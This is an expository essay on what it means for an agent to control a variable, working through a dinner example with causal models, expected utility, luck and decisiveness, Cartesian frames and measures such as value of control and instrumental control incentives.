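# What it means for an agent to control a variable

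## Outcomes, events and variables

People speak of controlling a room's temperature, a company's budget or the wine at dinner. Each of these could have turned out in more than one way, and controlling it has something to do with getting it to turn out as one wishes. One way to make this idea precise is to say that an agent controls a variable when the variable would take different values if the agent preferred different values of it. On this definition, a guest controls the colour of the wine when it would be white if she preferred white and red if she preferred red. The definition is a reconstruction, with parts taken from the theory of social power, causal modelling, decision theory and social choice theory (the study of how several people's preferences combine into one decision).

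Most of the difficulty comes from the words "variable", "would" and "preferred", which look ordinary but each have a standard technical meaning. A dinner with two dishes and two wines is enough to illustrate all three.

### The dinner

Ann is a guest. The kitchen settles whether the main course is fish or meat. A host chooses the wine, white or red, and Ann may send him a note beforehand asking for one or the other. Write F for the food and W for the wine. Ann likes some combinations better than others, and her utilities measure by how much:

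| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Meat | 5 | 8 |

An *outcome* is one way things could turn out, with every relevant detail settled. Fish with white wine is an outcome of the dinner, but white wine alone is not, because it leaves the food open. The colour of the tablecloth is not relevant, because Ann does not care about it and nothing else depends on it, so the model leaves it out.

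In *CP-nets*, a paper on compact ways to write down a person's preferences, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) define an outcome by giving each of a set of features one value from a list of possible values. Two features with two values each make four outcomes, and ten such features make 1,024. Boutilier and colleagues point out that asking people to assess every outcome directly is usually infeasible because there are so many.

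Ann's note is also a feature, and counting it would split each of the four outcomes according to what she wrote. But Ann doesn't value the note in itself, so four outcomes are enough until we consider the causes of the wine.

### Events and variables

An *event* is a set of outcomes. "The host serves white" is the set containing fish with white and meat with white, and it happens if the actual outcome is one of those two. "The wine suits the food" is the set containing fish with white and meat with red. A set of four outcomes has sixteen subsets, so the dinner has sixteen events, including the empty set, which cannot happen, and the full set, which always happens.

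A *random variable* is a function that gives each outcome one value. W gives the value "white" to two of the outcomes and "red" to the other two. "Random" is a little misleading, since the function itself involves no chance. Vigneaux (2017), in *Generalized Information Structures and Their Cohomology*, defines random variables on a set of outcomes alone and introduces probabilities separately. Ann's utility is also a random variable, with the values 10, 4, 8 and 5.

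Every variable sorts the outcomes into groups, one for each value. These groups form a *partition*, which is a family of non-empty sets, or cells, that don't overlap and together cover every outcome. W has a white cell and a red cell. Conversely, as Vigneaux notes, giving each cell of any finite partition a different label defines a random variable. He counts two variables as equivalent when they make the same partition, so if a host writes 0 for white and 1 for red, the resulting variable is equivalent to W.

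By that standard, there are fifteen variables on the four outcomes of the dinner. The coarsest is the constant, which puts all the outcomes into a single cell, and the finest is the pair (F, W), which gives every outcome its own cell. Ann's utility makes the same partition as (F, W) because her four numbers all differ. For example, anyone who learns that she got 8 can tell that she had meat with red wine.

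Events fit into this scheme as two-valued variables. The *indicator* of an event is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the dinner as described, the indicator of "the host serves white" makes the same partition as W. If the cellar also held a rosé, the indicator would still divide the outcomes into two cells, with red and rosé together in one, but "which wine the host serves" would divide them into three. Even with only two wines, there is a difference in emphasis, because the event singles out one cell while the variable treats all its values alike.

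Philosophers of language have drawn the same distinction. Plebani and Spolaore (2020), in *Subject Matter*, start from David Lewis's proposal that a subject matter is a partition of the possible worlds, or equivalently a question. The number of stars has one cell for the worlds without stars, one for the worlds with exactly one star, and so on. Any sentence also has a "binary" subject matter with two cells, one where the sentence is true and one where it is not. Plebani and Spolaore argue that the binary version is in general a poor account of what a sentence is about. On the binary account, "John is in London or Paris" and "John is in London or Berlin" have independent subject matters, although both are plainly about where John is. Similarly, "The wine is white" most naturally answers the question which wine the host serves, and only in special contexts the question whether he serves white.

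The comparison with questions also shows two ways a proposed variable can fail to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory on which the meaning of a question is a partition whose cells are the complete answers. But many questions have a presupposition, as "Which wine does the host serve?" presupposes that he serves exactly one. If he might serve both or neither, some outcomes have no value of W, and W needs further values to be a function on all the outcomes.

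The other problem is that conditional questions fit the theory badly. Consider "If the kitchen sends fish, will the wine be white?" When the kitchen sends meat, it is unclear which cell the outcome belongs in. On one natural reading, both answers are true of that outcome, so the cells overlap and don't form a partition. The four outcomes specify only what the guests eat and drink, and we would need a model of causes to say what they would have drunk with a different dish.

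### Preferences and expected utility

A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues use the standard version, a total preorder, in which the person can compare any two outcomes, ties are possible, and the ranking is transitive (if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c). Ann's ordering, from best to worst, is fish with white, meat with red, meat with white, fish with red.

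Examples like Ann's are common in this literature. In one worked example in *CP-nets*, someone wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, and *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives red with meat and white with fish as "a common example" of a preference about one feature that depends on another. Ann's ranking of whole outcomes does not imply that she has any preference over the wine itself.

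The ordering alone is often not enough to act on, because Ann must write her note before she knows the food. *Expected utility* accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose the chance of fish is one in four. If the wine is sure to be white, Ann's expected utility is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25. If it is sure to be red, her expected utility is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8 = 7, so red is the better choice.

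The sizes of the numbers matter here, not just their order. If the value of meat with red were 6 instead of 8, Ann would still rank the four outcomes in the same order, but red would come to 5.5, which is less than white.

These sums treat the colour of the wine as given, but Ann can choose only what to write. For each note, she needs the probability that each outcome would come about if she sent it. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman follow the statistician Leonard Savage in distinguishing acts, over which the decision maker has complete control; the state of the world, over which she has none; and consequences, which acts and state determine together, and over which she "might have some level of control". Ann's note is an act, the kitchen's plans and the host's temperament belong to the state, and the wine is a consequence. "Some level" is vague, and a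 theory of control has to make it precise.

### A causal model of the wine

A *structural causal model* gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its causes and from background conditions. The values of the background conditions come from outside the model, and they determine the values of all the variables as long as no variable directly or indirectly causes itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the method with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, and the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat.

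For the dinner, let N be Ann's note, with the values "white", "red" and "none". Three background conditions complete the picture: the kitchen's plan K, the host's own taste in wine T, and H, which records whether he heeds notes or ignores them. Then:

- F = K. The food is whatever the kitchen planned.
- W = N if Ann sends a note and the host heeds notes. Otherwise W = T.

N has no equation yet. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats a decision variable as having no function until the agent selects one, called the agent's *policy*. A policy may depend on what the agent observes beforehand. Ann observes nothing useful before she writes, so for her, choosing a policy means choosing a note. Once she has chosen, the model is an ordinary structural causal model.

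An *intervention*, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we intervene on the grill to make the flame low, the meat comes out rare while the gas level stays high. The intervention changes only the flame and its effects, so we don't infer that somebody turned down the knob. Likewise, do(W=white) describes a waiter swapping the bottles at the last moment, which changes neither the food nor what Ann wrote.

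Sending a note is weaker than do(W=white), because Ann sets only N, and whether the wine is white then depends on an equation that also involves the host. Shachter and Heckerman warn that the assumptions behind a clean intervention are strong. Their example is a software upgrade meant to fix bugs, which may also introduce new ones and so affect the quality of the system in a second way. A note might similarly offend the host and spoil the evening whatever he pours. The model above assumes that this does not happen, since N appears only in the equation for W.

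We can now use the model to work out what W would have been if Ann had sent the other note. Suppose she expected meat and asked for red, but the kitchen sent out fish. The host follows notes, so he poured red, and Ann got her worst outcome, worth 4. We now keep the background conditions K, T and H fixed, change N to "white", and compute again. The food is still fish, but the wine is now white, and Ann gets 10. If the host instead ignores notes and likes red, the same steps show that W is red whichever note Ann sends.

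Usually Ann will not know what kind of host she has, so she must assign probabilities to the background conditions and use the equations to calculate the probability of each outcome. Suppose the chance that he follows notes is 0.8, his own taste is equally likely to be white or red, and both are independent of each other and of the food. A note asking for either colour then brings that colour with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With the chance of fish still one in four, the expected utilities are 6.925 for the red note, 6.625 for no note and 6.325 for the white note. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define the value of a policy as an expectation of this kind and an optimal policy as one that maximises it, so Ann's optimal policy is to ask for red.

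After the meal, Ann knows that she asked for red and that the host poured red. This rules out the possibility that he ignores notes and likes white, so the probability that he heeds notes rises to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. That is also the probability that he would have poured white this evening if she had asked for it. The earlier figure of 0.9 applied before she sent her note, when she knew less about the host.

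Utilities, probabilities and causal equations are together enough to rank the things Ann might do. Conversely, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that if a person's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, related to the standard ones for counterfactuals, then some causal model, probability over background factors and utility on outcomes together represent those preferences. An observer could in principle infer what Ann believes about the causes of the wine from her preferences among interventions.

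If the host heeds notes, the wine depends on Ann's note, which depends on what she expects and likes. A host who ignores notes will serve the same wine whatever she writes. What must be true of the host, the kitchen and Ann's preferences for her to control W?

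## Why control concerns a variable and not an outcome

Suppose Ann wants red wine and gets it. On one view, whether she controlled the wine depends on whether her wanting red brought that result about, and how reliably. Control then concerns only the result she wanted, and the other colours don't matter. Writers call this result an outcome, a goal or a state of affairs. In the vocabulary used so far it is usually an event, since "red wine" doesn't specify the food, but "the outcome view" is a convenient name for the position.

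### Getting what one wants

In *Control*, the philosopher Stephen Kearns gives a version of the view on which an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if her pro-attitudes (wants, intentions and the like) non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. In his example, a tightrope walker controls his crossing because his intention to cross causes it and makes it likely.

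The word "non-deviantly" excludes cases in which a state of mind produces the result by accident. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) retells Donald Davidson's case of a climber who realizes he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His state of mind caused his companion's fall, but he did not control the fall. Kearns leaves open what makes causation non-deviant.

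He also describes three ways in which control over an object, such as the walker's body or the rope, comes in degrees. Effectiveness is how reliably the agent produces the action, fineness is how fine the movements are, and extent is how many states of affairs concerning the object the agent controls.

If control concerns an outcome, it is hard to explain how one agent can have finer control than another. Suppose two tenants both want their rooms at 20 degrees. One has a dial she can set anywhere from 15 to 25. The other has a heater with an on-off switch, which happens to bring the room to 20. Each tenant's desire causes a temperature of 20 degrees equally reliably. The tenant with the dial has finer control only because she could have had other temperatures, and those are not part of the outcome she produced.

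*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a related definition in trying to explain what people would lose if they lost control because of AI. On this definition, an agent is in control if she can choose goals that are realistic but "not a foregone conclusion", and can then reach them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. Travelling faster than light fails the test because nobody can do it, winning the lottery because nobody can do it reliably without cheating, and making the sun rise because it will rise anyway.

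Chin and colleagues avoid speaking of control *of* or *over* something. They argue that the phrase "someone controls something" hides the setting of goals, and that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. This is a good reason to care about results, but it does not follow that we can tell whether someone is in control by whether she gets the results she wants.

### Luck and decisiveness

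An agent can reliably get what it wants because someone else happens to want the same thing. The host described earlier usually heeds notes, and Ann's chance of red is 0.9 if she asks for it and 0.5 if she writes nothing. A second host might throw every note away and pour red on nine evenings out of ten. Ann's chance of red would be 0.9 with him too, but she would have no control over what he pours.

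The political theorist Brian Barry introduced terms for this difference, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out before criticising what Keith Dowding later made of them. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you try. With the first host, Ann's luck is 0.5 and her decisiveness 0.4. With the second, her luck is 0.9 and her decisiveness zero. The sums are equal, so her overall rate of success cannot distinguish the two hosts. (In voting theory a simple formula links decisiveness to success when all coalitions of voters are equally probable, but *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) stresses that this link is peculiar to that assumption.)

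In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful. But they dispute Dowding's claim that people are merely lucky when the way society works regularly gets them what they want without their having to act.

An agent can be decisive for one outcome without controlling the variable. Barry holds that an actor has more power the more opposition she can overcome, so he keeps her aim fixed and varies what other people want. A committee member who has a veto and wants a bill to fail can stop it however many of her colleagues support it, so she has a great deal of power by Barry's standard. But if she wanted the bill to pass, the veto would not help her against a hostile majority. To find out whether she controls the bill's fate, we have to vary her aim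 as well.

Kearns can deal with the host who throws notes away. Ann's wish for red causes nothing there, so by his definition she does not control the red wine, however probable it is. A harder case is a host who reads that Ann wants red and pours it, but who would have picked red himself if she had asked for white or sent nothing. Her wish led him to pour red by an ordinary causal route, and given that wish, red was certain, but no note could have brought her white.

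Kearns's definition counts this as control if "make probable" means only that the result is probable given the wish, but not if it means *raise* the probability, because red was certain already. Kearns lists what the phrase means among his open questions, along with whether control requires the ability to do otherwise.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made cases of this kind famous. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones poisons Smith, and a man named Black stands ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. On their definitions, the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death and Jones intends the death. But if Black is certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, because it depends on how much more likely his act made the death than an alternative would have. They add that such certainty is unrealistic, and that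 any doubt about whether Black could persuade Jones makes the degree positive.

It is hard to accept that Jones, a deliberate poisoner, deserves zero blame. The verdict is easier to accept if it concerns only his inability to affect whether Smith lived. Similarly, Ann's note can be a cause of the wine being red even though she had no control over its colour.

### Foregone conclusions

Chin and colleagues guard against luck by excluding foregone conclusions. Humanity does not control the sunrise, they argue, because the sun will almost certainly rise regardless of any reasonable action. Applying this test to a goal requires knowing what would happen if the agent acted differently, since a goal passes only if some available course of action would leave it unachieved, or at least in doubt. The goal is therefore a variable with two values, achieved and not achieved, and the test is whether the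 agent makes a difference to which value it takes.

They also give a second test for the exclusion, by which a goal is a foregone conclusion if inaction reliably achieves it. The two tests give the same result for the sunrise but can differ in other cases. Suppose a host always pours Ann red wine if she requests red in a note, and white otherwise. If Ann wants red, she writes the note and gets it, so she is in control. If she wants white, she gets it by doing nothing, so white is a foregone conclusion by the inaction test. Barry's terms give a similar result, since her luck is then 1 and her decisiveness 0.

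If we ask whether Ann controls the wine's colour, rather than whether she controls its being white, the answer doesn't depend on her taste. She can have either colour, and she gets one of them by staying silent. It would be strange if she gained and lost control as her taste changed, while the host and the notes she could send stayed the same. Chin and colleagues describe a controller as repeatedly sensing its surroundings, deciding and intervening, but they allow that it may decide to do nothing. A heating system that stays off on a mild day is still controlling the temperature.

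They also require that an agent be able to re-set her goals, by adding new ones or replacing old ones. One of their examples is a person who wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20. If the staff ask for 24 and she makes that her goal, she can't achieve it when the heating can hold only 20. In this example, re-setting the goal requires a variable with several attainable values.

But a new goal need not concern the same variable as the old one. In another of their examples, a job applicant gives up on finding work and claims unemployment benefits or retires early. Someone might adapt in this way all her life, reaching each new goal, without ever being able to choose her salary or the temperature of her office. The definition therefore requires alternatives to each goal and a supply of other goals, but these other goals don't have to be different values of one variable, as they do when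 we say that someone controls the temperature.

### Two-way powers

Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* says that an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that she can voluntarily determine *whether* it occurs. He treats the degree of her power as the extent to which the outcome is under her control. In terms of variables, she determines the value of an indicator, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

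Accounts of power often add that the outcome would not have occurred without the exercise of power. Gilabert notices that somebody else might have brought it about anyway, and answers that it would not have arisen in exactly the same way. This is true of the host who would have picked red himself, because without Ann's note he would have poured red by his own choice and not at her request. But this answer changes the variable from the colour to whether the host pours red *because Ann asked*. Ann settles the new variable but still does not settle the colour.

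Philosophers of action have a related notion, the *two-way power*, which is the power to do something or to refrain from doing it. An agent exercises this power by taking one option when it was up to the agent which to take. An agent can refrain only from something it could do if it tried, so a person who isn't levitating is not refraining from levitating. A two-way power is also more than a power to act plus a separate power to refrain. Ann can blink and can keep her eyes open, but when she blinks without noticing, she has not picked one over the other, so she has not exercised a two-way power.

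Philosophers disagree about what "up to the agent" requires. Incompatibilists hold that a choice is up to the agent only if nothing, except perhaps the agent herself, determines it beforehand, and she can act against even her strongest desire. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be up to her even if her circumstances and desires determine it. They think she can still do otherwise in a more general sense, which leaves out some details of her situation. The definition of control examined here fits the compatibilist view better, because it depends on what would happen if the agent preferred something else, not on whether she could act against the preference she has.

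In either version, a two-way power over an act need not extend to its effects. Ann has a two-way power to send a note whichever host she dines with. If the host pours red whether or not she sends it, she has no two-way power over the wine.

### Intending to affect a variable

The theory of intention also separates a variable from its values. To test whether an agent intended to affect a variable by some act, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fixing the variable at the value it would have after that act, and ask whether some alternative act would then be at least as good for her. If so, she had no further reason for the act, and she intended to affect the variable. When an agent has several aims, they look for a smallest set of variables that passes this test when fixed together, and she intends to affect every variable in it. The alternatives they consider vary with the case, and often the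 only one is doing nothing.

Ann's request for red passes this test. With the first host, the request is worth 6.925 to her and sending no note is worth 6.625. If the wine would turn out the same without the request, sending no note would also be worth 6.925, and she would have no reason to write.

Intending a particular *value* takes more than intending to affect the variable. The agent must also consider the value a possible result of her act and expect no other possible value to be better for her. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a doctor removes part of a patient's cancerous lung, knowing that the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived or died, but did not intend the death.

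Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that on these definitions an agent can intend a result she does not believe she can influence. Suppose that in the dinner example the host has something to celebrate on one evening in ten and pours champagne whatever anyone has written, but otherwise behaves as before. Ann knows this and asks for red, though she likes champagne best. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to bring about champagne, because she intends to affect which wine he pours and champagne is the possible result she would most like.

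Ward and colleagues avoid this by asking about the result directly. Roughly, an agent intends to cause a result if a different act would be just as good for her were it guaranteed to cause that result too. In their final version, the guarantee applies only in particular circumstances where the original act leads to the result, and it covers no more results or circumstances than necessary. On celebration evenings the host pours champagne even if Ann is silent, so guaranteeing champagne after silence adds nothing, and she does not intend the champagne. She does intend red on the evenings when her note causes it.

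Likewise, a claim that an agent controls a variable has to specify which of its values the agent can bring about. Ann has some influence over which wine the host pours, because she can use her note to get him to pour white or red, but she cannot get him to pour champagne.

### Functions and pairs

An agent *can make a variable take each of its values* if, for every value, she has an available act after which the variable has that value. The variable must have at least two values. A constant has its only value whatever anyone does, so without this requirement everyone would count as controlling constants, such as whether the sun rises. This ability does not depend on what the agent prefers.

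An agent who can make a variable X take any of its values can do the same for any non-constant function of X. Suppose Y = f(X) and y is a value Y can take. Then f(x) = y for some value x of X, and the agent has an act that makes X equal to x. The same act makes Y equal to y. For example, if Ann can choose white, red or rosé from the cellar, she can also settle whether the wine is white. In terms of partitions, each cell of Y is made up of one or more cells of X, and the agent can reach it by reaching any of them.

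An agent can control whether a variable takes a particular value without controlling the variable. If the host lets Ann decide only whether the wine is white, and otherwise chooses between red and rosé himself, she controls whether it is white but not which colour it is.

An example from Ward and colleagues shows that an agent can decide an outcome without having any influence over one of the variables it depends on. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If the submarines follow the signals, the spy can decide whether they enter the minefield. That outcome depends on where the mines are and where the submarines go, and the spy has no influence over where the mines are.

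An agent may also be able to make X take each of its values, and Y take each of its values, without being able to do the same for the pair (X, Y). Suppose one switch turns two lamps on and off together. An agent with the switch can have either lamp on or off. But the pair has four values, and she can reach only two of them, because she can't have one lamp on and the other off. She also can't change whether the lamps match, which is a function of the pair but not of either lamp alone.

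The more values two variables have, the more pairs of values an agent may be unable to reach, even if she can reach every value of each variable. If X has m values and Y has n, there are m × n pairs, but she may be able to reach only as many as the larger of m and n. For example, if two lamps each have ten brightness levels and one dial always sets both to the same level, she can reach only ten of the hundred combinations.

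Controlling two variables can also require the same limited means. Suppose the kitchen and the host both do as guests ask, but Ann may make only one request. If she asks for nothing, they serve fish with red wine, which is her worst outcome. She can ask for meat and get meat with red, or ask for white and get fish with white, her favourite. So she can have either food and either wine, but not meat with white, because that would take two requests. Each outcome of the dinner is one value of the pair (F, W). To choose freely among outcomes, Ann would have to be able to reach all four values, but she can reach only three.

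## Dependence on the agent's actions

Whether Ann can get white wine depends on what she is able to do and on how the rest of the evening is arranged. To keep the two apart, call a complete setting of the background conditions (the kitchen's plan, the host's taste, whether he heeds notes) a *state*. Write X(s, a) for the value a variable X takes if the state is s and the agent performs action a. In a state s, X depends on the agent's actions over a range of values R when

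for every value x in R, there is an available action a such that X(s, a) = x.

An agent meets the *action condition* in a given state if it can make the variable take each value in a range R of at least two values. Doing nothing counts as an action, and the agent need not know which action leads to which value.

### Unresponsive variables

Shachter and Heckerman call a variable X *unresponsive* to a decision if we believe that X(s, a) = X(s, a′) for every state s and every pair of options a and a′, and *responsive* otherwise. The food at the dinner is unresponsive to Ann's note, because in any given state the kitchen sends out the same dish whatever she writes.

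Every unresponsive variable fails the action condition, and so do some responsive ones. A variable is responsive if two options give different results in even one state. If the host heeds notes on one evening in a thousand, the wine is responsive to Ann's note, although she can't affect it on the other 999. And if the cellar holds white, red and rosé but notes only switch the host between white and red, the wine is responsive even though Ann can't get rosé. Responsiveness and the action condition agree for a two-valued variable in a single state, because two actions with different results then produce both values.

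Responsiveness is also different from correlation. Shachter and Heckerman point out that a variable unresponsive to a decision is probabilistically independent of it, but a variable that is independent of a decision can still respond to it. Suppose a host chooses white or red wine with equal probability, then switches to the other colour if any note arrives. The probability of white is one half whether or not a note arrives. A record of a thousand of his dinners would show no correlation between notes and wine, even though the colour at each dinner depended on whether a note arrived.

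Whether a variable is responsive depends on which decisions the agent can make. In one of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, a patient's genotype is unresponsive to the choice of drug treatment, but it becomes responsive if gene therapy is also an option. Anyone who claims that an agent controls a variable therefore needs to specify which actions are available to the agent.

### Settings that nobody can bring about

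A causal model lets us calculate the effects of do(X=x) for any of its variables, even if nobody can set X. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield call this mismatch the "intervention–feasibility gap" in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*.

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of an automated process that a human operator can abort. The operator aborts if an alarm shows and there is enough time to respond, and something bad happens unless the operator aborts. Suppose the alarm shows but the time is too short. The operator then can't prevent the bad outcome, but the model makes it look as though they could, because do(operator aborts) sets the action regardless of the time available. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest asking instead what made the time so short, such as the speed of the automation or a slow interface.

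The same gap affects advice. When a rule rejects an application, one standard method for advising the applicant looks for a small change in their features that would reverse the decision. The applicant may have no way of making that change.

Their remedy keeps the causal model and adds a description of what each agent can do. Each agent can set some variables directly. Setting one uses resources such as time or money, and is possible only if a certain condition holds, which may depend on what she can observe. A result is feasible for an agent if it follows in the ordinary causal model from some sequence of these actions that she can carry out, with enough resources for each when she takes it.

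The action condition requires each value in the range to be feasible from the same starting point, but the agent doesn't need enough resources to bring about all of them. If Ann has only one sheet of paper, she can use it to ask for white or to ask for red, so the wine meets the condition as long as the host follows what she writes.

This account of control presupposes some control, since the model takes as given which variables an agent can set directly. Shachter and Heckerman similarly assume that we control our acts. Both accounts start from the few things an agent controls directly and work out what else she can control through them.

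An agent who could perform do(X=x) for every x would have more than the action condition requires. Shachter and Heckerman define an *atomic intervention* as a decision with one option for each value of X, plus an option to leave X alone. Choosing a value must give X that value in every state, and the decision may affect other variables only through X. The action condition doesn't rule out other side effects. One of their illustrations is a wish made on a monkey's paw, which affects the family's safety as well as its wealth. Someone with such a paw might be able to choose how rich to be and still have good reason not to use it.

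### One action for every state, or one for each

So far the state has been fixed. If it can vary, the action condition can be extended in two ways, which differ in the order of "every state" and "some action":

- *Uniform*: for every value x there is an action a such that, in every state s, X(s, a) = x.
- *State by state*: for every value x and every state s there is an action a such that X(s, a) = x.

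The uniform version implies the other, because an action that works in every state works in each one. The table shows what the original host pours in each of four states (the food makes no difference here).

| | Heeds notes, likes white | Heeds notes, likes red | Ignores notes, likes white | Ignores notes, likes red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann asks for white | white | white | white | red |
| Ann asks for red | red | red | white | red |
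| Ann sends nothing | white | red | white | red |

If only the first two columns are possible, Ann meets the uniform condition. In those columns, the top row is all white and the middle row is all red, so she doesn't need to know the host's taste. If all four columns are possible, she meets neither condition, because no action changes the wine in the last two.

The contrary host separates the two conditions:

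| | Sets out white | Sets out red |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends a note | red | white |
| Ann sends nothing | white | red |

Each column contains both colours, so in either state some action would bring white and another would bring red. But neither row is all white or all red, so neither action guarantees a colour. Ann can have whichever colour she likes only in the sense that some action would bring it, and she can't tell which one unless she knows which bottle is on the table.

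If she can see the bottle before she decides, she can also follow a plan such as "send a note if he has set out red, and otherwise send nothing". This plan gives her white, and the opposite plan gives her red, in both states. In general, an agent who observes the state before acting can combine the actions that work in each state into a single plan that works in all of them, so whenever the state-by-state condition holds, the uniform one does too.

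Tables like these are *Cartesian frames*, which model agency using a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. In a Cartesian frame, an agent can *ensure* an event if it happens everywhere in some row, and can *prevent* an event if it happens nowhere in some row. She *controls* an event if she can do both. If the host is sure to follow notes, Ann can ensure white by asking for white and prevent it by asking for red, so she controls whether the wine is white.

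Control in this sense applies to events but extends easily to variables. If an agent can ensure each of two or more values of X, she can also prevent each of them by ensuring a different one. So she meets the uniform action condition for X exactly when she controls every event of the form "X has the value x". She keeps this control if she is given more rows or if columns are removed.

Frames also show that an agent cannot freely base her action on a variable she controls. Suppose the host follows Ann's note, and Ann plans to ask for red if the wine is going to be white and for white otherwise. If the wine is going to be white, she asks for red and gets red, which is a contradiction. She can base her note on the bottle the contrary host has set out because she cannot affect which bottle it is.

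Adding a column can remove all of an agent's control over a variable. Suppose a flood might cancel the dinner before Ann has a chance to write. In that state she gets no wine whatever she does, so she can't ensure white or red. Strictly speaking, this means she doesn't control the wine even on a dry evening when the host would do as she asks. Since we can nearly always think of some such disaster, the uniform condition may imply that nobody controls anything.

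*The Mystery of Agency* discusses a similar problem about the word "can". A physician, Jill, ought to give a patient the drug in a certain package, but the package might be empty, or she might be about to have a seizure. If we take these possibilities seriously, she can be sure only of *trying* or *willing* to give the drug. Schwarz suggests that when we ordinarily talk about what people can do, we set far-fetched possibilities aside, and that which ones we may set aside depends on the conversation. But we may never set aside what is actually the case, so if somebody has swapped the drugs, Jill can't give the one on the label.

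The same approach works for control. "Ann controls the wine" means that she meets the uniform condition over the states we are not entitled to ignore. On a dry evening, we may ignore the flood. If the host in fact throws notes away, we may not ignore that state, however unusual such hosts are. Some claims of control therefore depend on context, but it is hard to see how to avoid that without giving up the claims.

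### The bottle drawn at random

A third host serves water unless a guest writes to him. If one does, he shuts his eyes and takes a bottle from a rack of white and red wine. Ann sends nothing, and everyone drinks water.

If she had written, she would have had wine, and it might have been white. But nothing she could have written would have guaranteed white or guaranteed red, because the host was going to choose with his eyes shut. The case adapts one by the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson about a coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. That person could have made the coin land heads or tails, but could not have determined which.

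Ann can prevent white by staying silent, but she cannot ensure it, so she does not control whether the wine is white. She does control whether there is any wine. The drink, as a variable with the values white, red and water, is responsive to her note, which raises the chance of white from zero to about a half. But it fails the action condition because she can ensure only one of its three values, water.

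An agent influences a variable if some action of hers would change its value or the probabilities of its possible values. She controls it only if she can settle which value it takes, so influence is weaker than control. Influence that falls short of control can be greater or smaller, which calls for a measure of degree. But however much an agent's actions affect a variable, she does not control it if she can never choose its value.

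### Having an effect and having a use for it

Agents can often influence variables they would not bother to influence, and they often want to influence variables they cannot. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three notions that are easily confused. Let D be the agent's decision and U the agent's utility.

First, X may *respond* to the decision, as above: X(s, d) ≠ X(s, d′) for some state s and some options d and d′.

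Second, X has positive *value of control* if the agent would do better were she allowed to choose how X is determined:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where π is her policy, g is a new equation for X, and U_g is her utility once g has replaced the old equation. The new equation may use only the causes that X already has.

Third, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if the decision's effect on X matters to the agent's utility. Let U_{X_d} be the utility she would get if X took the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while everything else that depends on her decision stayed as it was. The incentive exists, given what she has observed, if

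E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] under every optimal policy.

The dinner example shows how much value of control and an instrumental control incentive can differ. With the original host, Ann's best policy is to ask for red, which gives her an expected utility of 6.925. If she could fix the colour herself, she would choose red and get 7, so the wine's value of control is positive but small, at 0.075. If the wine instead took the colour it would have had without a note, her expected utility would fall to 6.625, so there is also an instrumental control incentive on the wine.

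Her note does not affect the food, so there can be no such incentive on it. But control of the food would be worth far more to her than control of the wine. If she controlled the food, she would have the kitchen send fish, ask for white, and expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The value of control measures what an agent would gain from controlling a variable, whether or not the agent can actually control it.

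It also depends on what the choice of wine can respond to. Suppose the host looks at the food before he picks a bottle, though at present this doesn't affect his choice. Then a new equation for the wine may include the food as a cause, so Ann could have white with fish and red with meat, for an expected utility of 8.5. Shachter and Heckerman use "value of control" only for the gain from choosing the best rule of this kind, which here is 1.575. They call the gain from fixing a single value the "value of do", which here is 0.075.

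A variable can respond to Ann's decision without being of any use to her. For example, sending a note changes whether there is paper in the host's bin, but Ann doesn't care about that, and nothing she cares about depends on it.

The contrary host's wine responds to Ann's note in every state, and she would benefit from fixing it at red. But if she can't see which bottle he has set out, sending a note doesn't change the chances of each colour, and her expected utility is 6.625 either way. So there is no instrumental control incentive, even though for each colour there was an action that would have brought it about.

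| | Responds to the note | Positive value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, original host | yes | yes | yes |
| Food | no | yes | no |
| Paper in the bin | yes | no | no |
| Wine, contrary host | yes | yes | no |

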